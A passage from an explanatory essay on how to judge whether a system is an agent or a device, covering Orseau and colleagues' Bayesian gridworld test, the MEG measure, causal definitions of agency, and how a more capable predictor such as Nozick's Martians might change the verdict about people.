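to $M_d$. In a run of random moves, for instance, the triangle faced a wall after moving up on four occasions and happened to go right every time. The factor is $3! \times 4!/7!$, or 1 in 35, where blind guessing would give 1 in 256. A system that reacts consistently therefore soon becomes easy to predict as a device.

The experimenters could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so the test scores paths regardless of what produced them. For each mixture, they report a log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the path, so lower is better. The odds below follow from the difference between the two losses.

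| Movement | Device loss | Agent loss | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Changing goals, agents may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
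| Changing goals, agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 1 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

For the magenta path, the agent mixture gave the observed moves a probability of $e^{-11.31}$, about 12 in a million. The device mixture gave them $e^{-18.16}$, about 13 in a billion. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but only their ratio matters:

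$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{e^{-11.31}}{e^{-18.16} + e^{-11.31}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6.85}} \approx 0.999$$

On the circling path the agent mixture did worse than blind guessing, which would lose 34.66 over 25 steps, because none of the four balloons explains going round and round. The wall-following path looks more purposeful, and Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls is not among the four goals, and "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the path very well. (They list a gap of 17.24 between the two descriptions here, although the losses they report differ by 25.46. Either figure makes the triangle a device.)

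The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gives much higher odds for "agent" than the direct run to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours, and a longer path also provides more evidence. A high probability of being an agent therefore does not mean that the system pursues its goal well. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask instead to what extent we can see a system as optimising a goal.

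In the run with the changed goal, the triangle sets off as if towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Psychology research had found that people often change goals partway, so Orseau and colleagues built a second agent mixture in which an agent may drop its current goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, which makes switches rarer over time. Under this mixture, the path fits an agent well, although the green balloon becomes the clear target only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor. Without switching, the path looks like very poor pursuit of any single balloon, and the test strongly favours the device description. The triangle's moves are the same in both cases, so the different result comes from the observer's assumptions about what agents can do.

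For the random moves, the test gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but neither mixture predicts the moves better than blind guessing, which would lose 138.63 over 100 steps. The calculation assumes that every path comes from one mixture or the other, so the 0.92 only means that "device" is the better of two poor explanations.

### Which goals count

All these numbers come from comparing two particular model classes. The agents have a map and four possible destinations, while the devices have no map and almost no memory. A device that tracked its position might predict the magenta path much better, and an agent with the goal of staying near a wall might explain the wall-following.

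If we allow any goal at all, the agent class becomes too flexible. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. We can always find such a combination by attributing to the system the belief that if it ever behaves differently, it will permanently lose any chance of success. The circling triangle, for example, would circle because it believes that any other movement would ruin its chances. McGregor, who worked on the 2018 test, and his colleagues name that test as an approach that would need to overcome this problem.

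The gridworld version avoids this problem because its short list of goals leaves out such contrived ones. With a longer list, the weights would have to discount them instead. A goal that spells out every move takes about as long to write down as the moves themselves, so a rule that favours short descriptions would give it little weight. That seems a reasonable fix, but the result then depends on the rule. Abel and colleagues argue that any principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones is an arbitrary choice.

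McGregor and colleagues also stress that a description by goals and a description by mechanism are two explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. Bayes' rule does make them compete, but Orseau and colleagues agree that we can describe every physical system either way, and they present the result as a measure of how much sense it makes to call the system an agent. The 0.999 for the magenta path is such a measure, not the chance that the triangle has a goal hidden inside it.

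The error rate is another simplification, because it spreads mistakes evenly over all the moves that are not best. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate text versions of similar grids. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. An observer who expected evenly spread mistakes would miss that pattern. People's mistakes often follow patterns too, like those of Stich's boy at the lemonade stand, so a test that used this error model on people would underrate the goal-based description.

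### From balloons to Go

Orseau and colleagues did not run the test on their most striking example, AlphaGo's policy network. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, rewarding it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

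The goal "it wants to win" takes only a few words, but it predicts nothing until someone works out which moves win. This is quick in the gridworld. In Go, with about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, Silver and colleagues call exhaustive search infeasible, so nobody can list the best moves that the formula requires. An observer could use a strong Go program's moves instead, but that would make the agent description much more complex. The goal also suits the improved network better than the original, which learned only to imitate. "It plays what a human expert would play" describes the original network and is just as short as "it wants to win".

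The other half of the comparison has changed since 2018, because researchers can now interpret some of the "apparently arbitrary" weights. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that plays chess without search, though *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes such networks as master rather than grandmaster strength. Lin, Jin and colleagues trained substitute layers that approximate the network's computation with only a few units active at a time. Many of these units represent something a chess player would recognise, such as an enemy knight or the squares a bishop can reach.

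In one position White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. An observer who assumed that the network wants to win would expect that move, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to units that overrate a defensive consideration. The mechanistic model therefore explains a result that the goal-based model could only count as an error. But it took a detailed study of the network's interior, and it is still far longer than "it wants to win".

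Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a version of the test that would work outside small gridworlds. They generated some behaviours at random and others by picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal behaviour for it. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and used its output as $P(\text{agent})$. In a simulated taxi game, they scrambled 70 to 80 of a trained taxi's choices so that it got stuck in loops, but the classifiers still rated it about as goal-directed as before. They also trained a classifier to separate language models by how sparse their training signal was, and it carried over to a second dataset. But how a model was trained is only loosely related to whether it has a goal.

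Another open question is whether the test agrees with human judgement, which Orseau and colleagues left for later work. *Mental inference* offers a partial answer. Its participants watched short animations and could accurately infer an agent's mental capacities within a few seconds. Its model of how they did so is also a Bayesian comparison, but it compares kinds of mind with each other rather than with devices.

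For Orseau and colleagues, the verdict is relative to the observer's prior knowledge and its efficiency with each stance. Prior knowledge determines which devices and goals enter the sums, and with what weights. Efficiency determines which of those terms the observer can calculate. Suppose an observer of the magenta path had seen the experimenter's list of moves beforehand. "Play back this list" is a device description that gives the path a probability of 1. Even with a weight of one in a thousand, it would change the odds from 940 to 1 for "agent" to about 80 to 1 for "device".

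## How the verdict changes as the predictor improves

A predictor can have four advantages over a human observer. It can have more observations of what people do. It can have more computing power, which lets it work out the implications of a description that a human could only write down. It can have better background knowledge about physics or people. And it can have mechanistic access, meaning that it observes the inner state of a system such as a person's brain, as well as the behaviour. Nozick's Martians have all four advantages, so his objection does not show which matters most. Some of these advantages can make a person look more like an agent.

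If a description takes $\ell$ bits to write down, the observer gives it a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ before seeing any evidence. The description's total is its length plus its log losses, also in bits, and each bit of difference between two totals doubles the odds in favor of the description with the smaller total. The length is counted once, while the losses keep growing as the observer makes more predictions.

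### When a longer model pays for itself

Imagine a person who keeps choosing among four options. The numbers that follow are an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real person. A goal-based model gives the option it predicts a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. If the person takes the predicted option nine times in ten, the model loses on average

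$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{3}{0.1} \approx 0.63 \text{ bits per choice.}$$

An exact mechanistic model gives every actual choice a probability of 1, so it has no prediction loss, but it is $L$ bits longer. Its total becomes smaller after $L/0.63$ choices.

| Extra length $L$ | Choices until "device" leads | Time at one choice per second |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ bits | 1.6 million | 18 days |
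| $1.6\times10^9$ bits | 2.5 billion | 80 years |
| $10^{14}$ bits | $1.6\times10^{14}$ | 5 million years |

The last row comes from a rough count of the brain's connections. In a conversation published by AIhub, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with the five to ten billion times a person's gaze settles on something in a lifetime. One bit per synapse gives $10^{14}$ bits. That may be too low, since a faithful model might also need glial cells or individual molecules. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) regard that question as unresolved in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The figure may also be far too high. Hinton's point was that a network with as many parameters per training example as the brain has synapses per glance can still learn. He trained one with about half a billion parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits,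 and it worked. An observer who counted a full bit for each parameter would have rejected that network before training.

People's behaviour also limits how many bits a better model can save. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a survey by Zheng and Meister found that people produce roughly 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and memory. The figure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as pressing another key. An 80-year life has about $2.5\times10^9$ seconds, so a person produces about $2.5\times10^{10}$ bits in a lifetime. Even a poor goal-based model would lose only about that much, which is 1/4,000 of $10^{14}$ bits.

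The ceiling depends on what the predictor has to forecast. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 39 bits per second for speech, which would raise the ceiling fourfold. It also reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. To recover $10^{14}$ bits in 80 years, a mechanistic model would have to save about 40,000 bits per second. It could not save that much by predicting whether the commuter catches her train, but it might if it had to predict the pull of every muscle on the way.

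More observations of behaviour do not reveal the mechanism either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A complete record of a person's choices would also contain too little information, if it holds $2.5\times10^{10}$ bits and describing the brain's wiring takes $10^{14}$ bits.

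A predictor that sees only behaviour must therefore use simpler device descriptions, such as a list of the person's habits. Suppose the best of these gives the right option a probability of 0.7. It loses about 1.36 bits per choice, 0.73 more than the goal-based model, so after 100 choices the evidence favours "agent" by about $10^{22}$ to 1. Compared with such a description, watching for longer only strengthens the case for calling her an agent.

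A model can also keep the better total score after it has stopped being the better predictor. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) had two simple models predict *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model used the preceding character and the other the preceding two, so the second had more to learn. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The more complex model predicted better after that, but its total did not catch up until about character 310,000. Ordinary Bayesian averaging kept following the worse predictor for those 210,000 characters. Van Erven and colleagues remove most of the delay by giving prior weight to sequences of models, which allows the best model to change partway through the text.

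Orseau and colleagues' test lets an agent switch goals, but it does not let the observer switch between describing something as an agent and describing it as a device. A predictor could therefore be getting its best forecasts from a mechanistic model while the odds accumulated over its lifetime still favoured "agent". Dennett asks whether the intentional stance is useful for prediction, which suggests judging by current forecasts rather than the accumulated odds. The label would then change sooner, but only once the predictor has a mechanistic model that works.

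### Better knowledge and faster calculation

In a thought experiment by McGregor and Chrisley, background knowledge determines whether a goal-like description is worth having. A scientist with no notion of beliefs or goals releases a ball down a rugged slope, and it drops through one of two chutes. A blob sits on the floor below. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under the chute the ball comes out of within five seconds. The scientist can say that the blob ends up where the ball comes out, and work backwards to which side of the floor it will be on after three seconds.

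She could instead list the release angles and speeds that send the blob to the left. But the slope is so irregular that the list would look like arbitrary numbers, and "it ends up where the ball comes out" is much shorter. If the ball went left whenever she released it to the left, she could describe the blob just as briefly by the release, without mentioning where the ball comes out. McGregor and Chrisley hold that goal-like descriptions are convenient when final conditions are easier to describe than initial ones.

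A more capable predictor can change which of the two is easier. If it knows the shape of the slope and can calculate the ball's path, it can replace the list of angles with a short program. McGregor and Chrisley note that the blob must somehow use information about the ball's release to find the correct chute, which is impressive to a scientist who can't do the same, but less so to a predictor that finds the slope easy.

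In the extreme case, a predictor could model a person by simulating the whole universe. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, though it would run extremely slowly. The predictor would also need the person's address in the program's output. Hutter allows 75 bits to pick out the sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the earth among the planets and 33 bits for one human among seven billion. The program and address together take about 160,000 bits. At 0.63 bits per choice, this description would overtake the goal-based model after 255,000 choices, or about three days at one per second.

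The estimate leaves out the outcomes of random events, which the laws do not determine. Hutter says that a complete theory must also specify this noise, but he ignores it here. A person's brain is wired partly by countless accidents of ancestry, growth and experience. If those accidents depend on chance, specifying them would add back much of the length that the ten pages seemed to save. Unlimited computing power would not remove that extra length, because it shortens the description only of what follows from the laws.

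Computing power helps the goal-based model too. In Go, a faster predictor could find better moves and so make sharper predictions about a player who wants to win. It could also compare thousands of possible journeys to find the one that suits the commuter. Faster calculation adds accurate terms to the sums for both agents and devices, so it could shift the odds either way.

### The brain as data

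Mechanistic access makes a much larger difference, but only under one way of counting bits. The test by Orseau and colleagues scores outputs *given the inputs*, so no description in the test has to predict or encode any of the roughly $10^9$ bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate flow into a person's senses.

Suppose the predictor reads the state of every synapse at seven o'clock and adds the reading to its inputs. The device description then no longer has to include those $10^{14}$ bits, only general rules for how brains change and how nerves move muscles. If those rules take as many bits as Hutter's ten pages, "device" becomes more probable than "agent" after three days. If the predictor already accepts the rules because they have predicted other things, they add almost no bits, and the lead of "device" grows by 0.63 bits with each choice, starting with the first. After 20 choices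 the lead is 12.6 bits, and the odds are about 6,000 to 1 that the person is a device.

The forecasts, the person, the measurements and the computer are the same in both calculations. The verdict stays "agent" for her whole life if the brain's state is part of the hypothesis, but becomes "device" in under half a minute if it is part of the input.

There is a good argument for counting the state as input. An observer who uses Bayes' rule is supposed to take account of everything it knows, and it seems odd to add a fact that a predictor can look up to the complexity of its theory. Astronomers do not regard Newton's theory as more complicated because they have to measure where Mars is tonight. But Hutter does count starting conditions towards a theory's complexity, because he wants a theory to account for all of an observer's experience, and a theory that took everything as given would explain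 nothing.

Treating the brain's state as an input also changes what the verdict is about, because it moves the system's boundary, and Abel and colleagues argue that agency partly depends on where that boundary is drawn. The system is then only whatever turns a brain state into movement. Finding that this remainder is a device would be unsurprising, because anything that might have counted as a want is now outside it. The objection is weaker if the predictor reads the state once, at seven in the morning, and calculates the rest of the day from it, because the brain that makes decisions at noon is still inside the system.

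A middle course is to charge for the brain but spread the cost over many people. If the mechanistic description has $S$ extra bits that apply to everyone and $P$ extra bits for each person, then for $N$ people it overtakes the goal-based model after

$$\frac{S/N + P}{0.63} \text{ choices per person.}$$

Suppose the shared part of the mechanistic model takes $10^{12}$ bits. Divided among a billion people, that is 1,000 bits each, which the model would make up over 1,600 choices. The part specific to one person, $P$, can't be divided this way. If $P = 10^9$ bits, the model needs about 50 years of choices to make up the difference, and if $P = 10^{14}$, a lifetime isn't enough. So a predictor that studied all of humanity could learn how human brains work in general using few bits per person, but it would still need the full number of bits for each person's memories and skills.

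Goal-based models have shared and personal parts as well. Nearly everyone gets hungry and dislikes being late, but catching the 8.25 train is specific to one commuter. The personal part is short, which is the goal-based model's main advantage. The gridworld test also favours goal-based models because it doesn't count the map towards the length of agent descriptions. A neighbour who predicts the commuter relies on a lot of knowledge about buses, taxis and offices, and a strict comparison would count that knowledge towards the goal-based model's length unless the mechanistic model needed it too.

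All of this is hypothetical for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species. To map the connections, researchers have to fix the brain chemically after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, so the map comes too late to predict the person's behaviour. Even when researchers have passive recordings, these often don't determine a model's parameters. Researchers can address this by stimulating or silencing particular neurons and seeing what changes.

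### Charging for length and for time

The weight $2^{-\ell}$ comes from a general theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff. His prior gives a sequence $s$ the probability that a general-purpose computer would print something beginning with $s$ if coin flips supplied its program:

$$M(s) = \sum_{p \to s} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ that print $s$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Running time does not matter. Orseau and colleagues propose a version of this prior as the ideal choice for devices when computation is unlimited. Using it affects whether a system is labelled an agent or a device.

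Among all computable devices there is an interpreter, a program that reads a reward function, works out the best actions and returns the corresponding probabilities. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, a goal of $\ell(u)$ bits reappears among the devices as a program of $c + \ell(u)$ bits that makes exactly the same predictions. Adding up over all goals gives

$$M_d(y \mid x) \ge 2^{-c}\, M_g(y \mid x).$$

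So "agent" can never lead by more than $c$ bits, however purposeful the behaviour. It can still beat "device", though. If $c$ is 1,000, the odds for "agent" could reach $2^{1000}$ to 1, but no higher.

A similar limit applies in the other direction if the reward functions are also unrestricted. For any device rule without randomness, some reward function gives 1 for following the rule and 0 for anything else, and the ideal agent with that reward behaves exactly like the device. The agent's description is longer than the device's by a fixed amount, plus about 31 bits over 2.5 billion choices, because the test averages over error rates and so always leaves some probability that the agent will make a mistake. The lead of 0.63 bits per choice in the illustration can add up without limit only because the goal-based model there is restricted to ordinary goals. If every computable goal and every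 computable device is allowed, the odds depend in the end on the length of the program needed to translate one kind of description into the other, which varies with the programming language.

Solomonoff's prior suits a predictor with no limits, and no computer can calculate it. The speed prior is a computable relative that also charges for running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a version in which a program that takes $t$ steps has its weight divided by $t$:

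$$S(s) = \sum_{p \to s} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,s)}$$

The speed prior penalizes a program that runs for $t$ steps by $\log_2 t$ bits, so doubling the running time adds one bit. The penalty for $10^{30}$ steps is about 100 bits, which is negligible compared with $10^{14}$ bits. The speed prior would therefore do little to exclude a detailed simulation of a brain.

Counting computation time weakens the interpreter's bound. An interpreter might plan by comparing every possible sequence of moves. With four options at each step, a plan of $T$ steps takes about $4^T$ comparisons, which adds a penalty of $2T$ bits. Listing the $T$ moves outright also takes $2T$ bits, so the interpreter saves nothing. More efficient planning methods, where they exist, avoid this problem. In a small grid, for example, a program can store the value of each cell and reuse it.

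Orseau and colleagues found that this prior may make everything look like an agent. Any device can be rewritten as an agent, and the value formula does not count toward the length of an agent description, while every step of a device program counts toward its length. They correct for this by penalizing agents, for example by giving a goal the weight $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, so that a 100-bit goal is weighted as if it were 200 bits long. They offer the doubling as an example and do not derive it. A different penalty would move the line between agents and devices, and the theory does not determine which penalty is right.

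The speed prior penalizes a trillion steps of computation by 40 bits, however capable the predictor is. Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can compute their prior in polynomial time, even approximately, and the method they give takes doubly exponential time, so a real predictor would have to use something cruder. Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that depends on the observer's computing limits and background knowledge, but do not construct one. The simplest such prior would ignore every program that exceeds the observer's time limit. As the limit rose, brain simulations would be included, but each would still be penalized for its length. On these assumptions, faster computers alone would not lead the predictor to see a single person as a device.

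### Better goals, and goals inside devices

So far the goal-based model's probability for the right option has stayed at 0.9 while its rival improved. A predictor with access to the brain could improve both models. If it detected that the commuter had misread the timetable, it could correct the belief it attributes to her and predict her mistake. Suppose this raises the probability of the right option to 0.99. The loss then falls from 0.63 to about 0.1 bits per choice. A mechanistic model that is 160,000 bits longer would need 19 days to overtake the goal-based model instead of three. If the mechanistic model were no longer than the goal-based one, 20 choices would give odds of only 4 to 1 for "device" instead of 6,000 to 1.

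Improved goal-based models might also include people's limits. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory and thinking time, could help to separate useful attributions of goals from contrived ones. A system may fall short of the best behaviour and still do as well as anything with its memory could. In one classic puzzle, a driver can't remember which junctions he has already passed, and his best policy is to turn off at random. Someone who ignored his memory limits would think he was making mistakes. These refinements make the goal-based model longer, however, and as long as its predictions are imperfect, an exact mechanistic model with no penalty for length will eventually predict better.

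The label is also less informative than it seems, because in the general version of the test a "device" can be any program, including one that plans. Suppose a description of the commuter consists of a planner, a list of what she wants, and a module that reads signs of tiredness from her brain and predicts when she will slip up. If this description is 100,000 bits longer than the plain goal-based model but saves 0.3 bits per choice, it makes up for its extra length after about 333,000 choices, or less than four days. The test then classifies her as a device, even though the program uses her goals in every prediction.

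This could not happen in the gridworld, because the devices there were too simple to plan. A "device" verdict there meant that simple reactions explained the path better than any of the four goals. But a class of devices that narrow would be useless to a far more capable predictor, and a wider one would include planners. The best-scoring program might simulate nerve cells, or it might contain an entry for the 8.25 train. Someone would have to look inside the program to find out which, because the odds depend only on its length, running time and predictions.

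## Definitions whose verdict does not depend on the predictor's ability

People can count as devices to Nozick's Martians only under a definition that compares predicting from goals with the observer's other ways of predicting. Several researchers have defined agency or goal-directedness without that comparison. Under one of these definitions, a perfect predictor and the commuter's neighbour might reach the same verdict about her, and their difference in ability would affect only how accurately they applied the definition.

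### Scoring a goal against chance

Like Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals to a system when they help us predict it. But in their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a goal only has to predict the system's behavior better than random guessing.

An observer begins by listing the system's decisions, the options at each one, and a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes. The goal alone does not yield a prediction, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take every average score the system could attain and find the most random behaviour that attains it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and a level of skill. For a single decision, these behaviours have the form

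$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the option, and $\beta$ represents skill. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the system comes closer to always taking the best option. (For a chain of decisions, the expected score also has to include the value of later choices.) The measure uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the system's actual behaviour $\pi$, and subtracts the result of guessing:

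$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s_D) - \log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum is over the decisions $D$. At each decision, $s_D$ is what the system can respond to and $n_D$ is the number of options.

In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor goes towards cheese at one end 80% of the time. Predicting its moves from the goal of getting the cheese, with the best-fitting $\beta$, gives an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal accounts for the behaviour, not whether the mouse succeeds.

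The person in the earlier illustration takes the predicted option out of four nine times in ten. The goal-based model loses 0.63 bits per choice and guessing loses 2 bits, so her MEG score is about 1.37 bits per choice. If someone builds an exact mechanistic model of her, "device" gains 0.63 bits per choice in the test by Orseau and colleagues, but her MEG score is still 1.37 because the formula contains no term for another model. The score also stays the same if the Martian can predict which hand she will use to open the door. Her goal favours neither hand, so the goal-based model gives each the same probability, does exactly as well as guessing, and adds nothing to the score.

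MEG also excludes Dennett's lectern, which has only one option and so can't score above $\log 1 = 0$. But it doesn't always exclude a falling stone. Suppose an observer describes the stone as choosing between up and down at each moment, with the ground as its goal, and the stone starts just high enough that it must choose down every time to get there in the time available. The stone then always takes the best option and so gets the maximum score. Newton's laws would do better than this description in a test that included them. In a test without them, the observer can exclude the stone only by not treating its movements as decisions.

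Much therefore depends on which variables the observer chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, if we allow any utility function over those actions. A perfect predictor could make this problem worse by counting the commuter's brain state among the things her goals may refer to, and writing a utility function that rewards whatever that state is about to make her do. Her score would then rise to the full 2 bits per choice, but only because the utility function was written to match her actions. If the predictor kept to the goal of catching the 8.25, reading her brain would not change her score.

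The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested a system on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The system behaved optimally every time, but its score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of trying when many ways of acting succeed. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, since the system always headed for the nearest squares and so fitted a narrower goal. By the same reasoning, the commuter may look more strongly directed at catching the 8.25 than at getting to work if a dozen other trains would also get her there. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that we can easily resolve the conceptual ambiguities in such measures, and proposes tying them to simulations of social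 practices.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. The stone is not an agent by this definition, because it would fall in the same way whatever its fall led to. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that a test based on compression, like that of Orseau and colleagues, could wrongly classify the rock as an agent because such a test considers only what a system actually does.

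The main example is another mouse, this time on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so the mouse should choose right. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, its behaviour depends on where the cheese is. If the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, it should choose left to end up on the right.

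Further changes can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter delivers cheese wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. As long as its position does affect whether it eats, the mouse would still respond to a change in how often cheese appears on each side. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into algorithms that take the results of such experiments and return a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are goals.

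Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when someone tells them that the consequences of their actions have changed. An exact simulator would reach the same verdict. It could also run tests that a human observer can't, such as rerunning a woman's Tuesday morning, telling her that the 8.25 train now leaves from a different station, and watching where she goes. It could do this without having the concept of wanting. It could also find the situations in which she doesn't adapt, such as a Saturday when she sets off for work out of habit. Kenton and colleagues allow that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

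The verdicts on machines differ from those of the compression test. If a thermostat's heater suddenly began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually can't adapt after training, so Kenton and colleagues would generally count the training process as an agent but not the finished network. Orseau and colleagues, however, used AlphaGo's policy network as a clear case of an agent.

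MacDermott and colleagues object that the method needs special variables that stand for the rules other variables follow. We can write the same causal model with or without these variables, and the method finds an agent only if we include them. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables are in the model, and that the model's level of detail may determine whether the method finds an agent at all.

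The method's verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose a Martian's model contains only particles. Each particle follows the same laws whatever the commuter's actions lead to, so no variable adapts, and the method should find no agent. If the model instead contains her departure time, the bus and the train, her departure time does adapt, and the method finds an agent. The neighbour would get the same two results from the same two models if he could do the calculations, so the Martian's computing power has no effect on the verdict.

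### Interpreting a system as if it had beliefs

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl have studied "as-if" agency, asking what it takes to treat a system consistently as an agent, whether or not it is "really" one. In Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, the observer is assumed to know the system's physical workings and checks whether they are consistent with some set of beliefs and goals, rather than comparing predictions. Biehl and Virgo admit that this is a strong assumption, but the Martians satisfy it.

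The observer first assigns each internal state of the system a belief, which is a set of probabilities for facts about the world that the system can't observe directly. When an input moves the system into a new state, that state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. The system's actions must also be the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs. The beliefs have to be consistent but need not be true.

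*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version in which a belief is a list of possibilities. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it as it was at 20. The room warms by a degree a minute while the heating is on and cools by a degree a minute while it is off. If the room starts at 19 with the heating on, its temperature will go 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and keep repeating that cycle. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21, because those are the only temperatures at which each state occurs.

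The thermostat's beliefs change as a reasoner's would. Someone who believes that the room is at 19 or 20, and heats it, should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then shows 21, the thermostat switches off and now believes "20 or 21". This belief is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget details. They prove that whenever a system can keep itself and its surroundings within some target range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update in this way and as acting to stay in the range.

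The theorem is so broad that even a doorstop can be interpreted as having beliefs. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, with attributed beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference is how closely a system's internal states are intertwined with its surroundings, but they do not define this precisely. By that standard, people would be much closer to the detective than to the doorstop, and a perfect predictor could check this in more detail than we can. Virgo and colleagues hold that a model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

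Usually more than one interpretation is possible. McGregor and colleagues describe an abstract decision problem that resembles this one. A woman who wants at least one job offer has applied for a job and thinks there is a 90% chance that she got it, but she hasn't heard. She applies for another job, which will help only if she didn't get the first. One observer concludes that she believes she failed. Another concludes that she thinks she probably succeeded and is applying in case she didn't. Both interpretations predict the second application. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system acts optimally for its goal, an observer can always attribute to it beliefs that assume it has not succeeded yet. So even a Martian who knew every application she would ever send might not be able to tell from them which belief she held.

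They also prove that a goal and a set of beliefs can single out one behaviour as best only if that behaviour is deterministic. The commuter's choices look partly random to her neighbour, so on his description no goal can specify them exactly. If a predictor that knows her brain state sees no randomness in them, at least one combination of goals and beliefs specifies everything she does, so greater ability has made a complete goal-based description possible. But the proof guarantees only the contrived combination in which she believes that any other movement would ruin her chances.

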